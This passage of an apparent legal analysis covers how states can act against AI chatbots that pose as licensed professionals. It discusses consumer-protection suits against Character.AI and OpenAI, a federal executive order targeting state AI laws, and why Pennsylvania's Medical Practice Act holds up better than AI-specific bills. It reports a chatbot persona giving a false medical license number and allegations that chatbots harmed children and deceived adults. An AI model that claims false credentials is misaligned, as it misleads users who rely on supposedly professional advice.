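The other large consumer cases are less about posing as a professional. Kentucky's January suit against Character.AI is mainly about the product's design and child safety. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Levy does not mention false credentials among the allegations, and ChatGPT claimed no license when White tested it in June. These suits show that states are willing to use consumer law against AI companies on a large scale, but they will not settle whether a fictional doctor may give a license number.

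The drawback of consumer law for a state is that deception depends on the overall impression a product makes, so Character.AI's notices that everything is fiction would be one of the main issues in the case. A state with a single well-documented claim to hold a license would have less to prove under licensing law. Consumer law is more useful against a pattern across thousands of characters, with paying customers, because the state can seek refunds, penalties and access to the company's records.

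### The federal order against state AI laws

All of this legislation faces some opposition from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI on their own. It directed the U.S. Attorney General to set up a group of lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws.

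Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike one down if it finds that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but an executive order can't do either by itself. Until Congress or a court acts, the order works mainly through the threat of lawsuits and lost money.

Pennsylvania's legislators did not seem very worried. Senator Lisa Boscola, a Democrat, told the Altoona Mirror, "We cannot wait for Congress," and a Republican colleague, Devlin Robinson, said he doesn't think about the federal position when he votes. In April, a House committee advanced measures that its chair presented as reaffirming the state's authority over AI (Ciresi, 2026). In the fall, 28 Republicans joined all 103 Democrats in the full House to pass a resolution urging the White House and the Justice Department to stop threatening states.

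The order's proposal to Congress is not supposed to override state laws on child safety, a category that would include most of both companion bills. The part about lawsuits has no such exception, although the Altoona Mirror reported that the order exempts state laws that protect children. Still, federal lawyers would be unlikely to start by challenging a state law about chatbots and suicidal teenagers.

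The Medical Practice Act is less exposed to the order than any chatbot law, mostly because the order is directed at state laws that regulate AI and the Act isn't an AI law. It applies to a man with a false diploma in the same way as to a company with a chatbot, and the legislature passed it long before anyone was thinking of language models. To put the Act on the list, the Commerce Department would have to object to how Pennsylvania enforces a general statute, and the same reasoning would threaten ordinary fraud and licensing laws in all 50 states.

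The order's specific objections don't fit the Emilie case well either. It singles out laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that require companies to make disclosures that violate the First Amendment. The number PS306189 was not a truthful output. Senate Bill 1090 would have been somewhat easier to attack than a ban on false license claims, because its reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human is a required disclosure. But a short factual notice is among the easier disclosures to defend.

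By the same reasoning, AB 489 is more exposed than the Medical Practice Act because it names AI and so could go on the list. In substance it is only slightly more exposed, because it forbids false statements about a state license, and it is hard to see what federal policy would require a state to tolerate them.

If a court ruled that a general statute didn't cover chatbots, the Department would have little to use against them until the legislature acted. Congress could also pass a law broad enough to limit how states apply general statutes to AI. For now, though, the Department has chosen the kind of law that the federal government would find hardest to challenge, and its case faces a bigger risk in Commonwealth Court.
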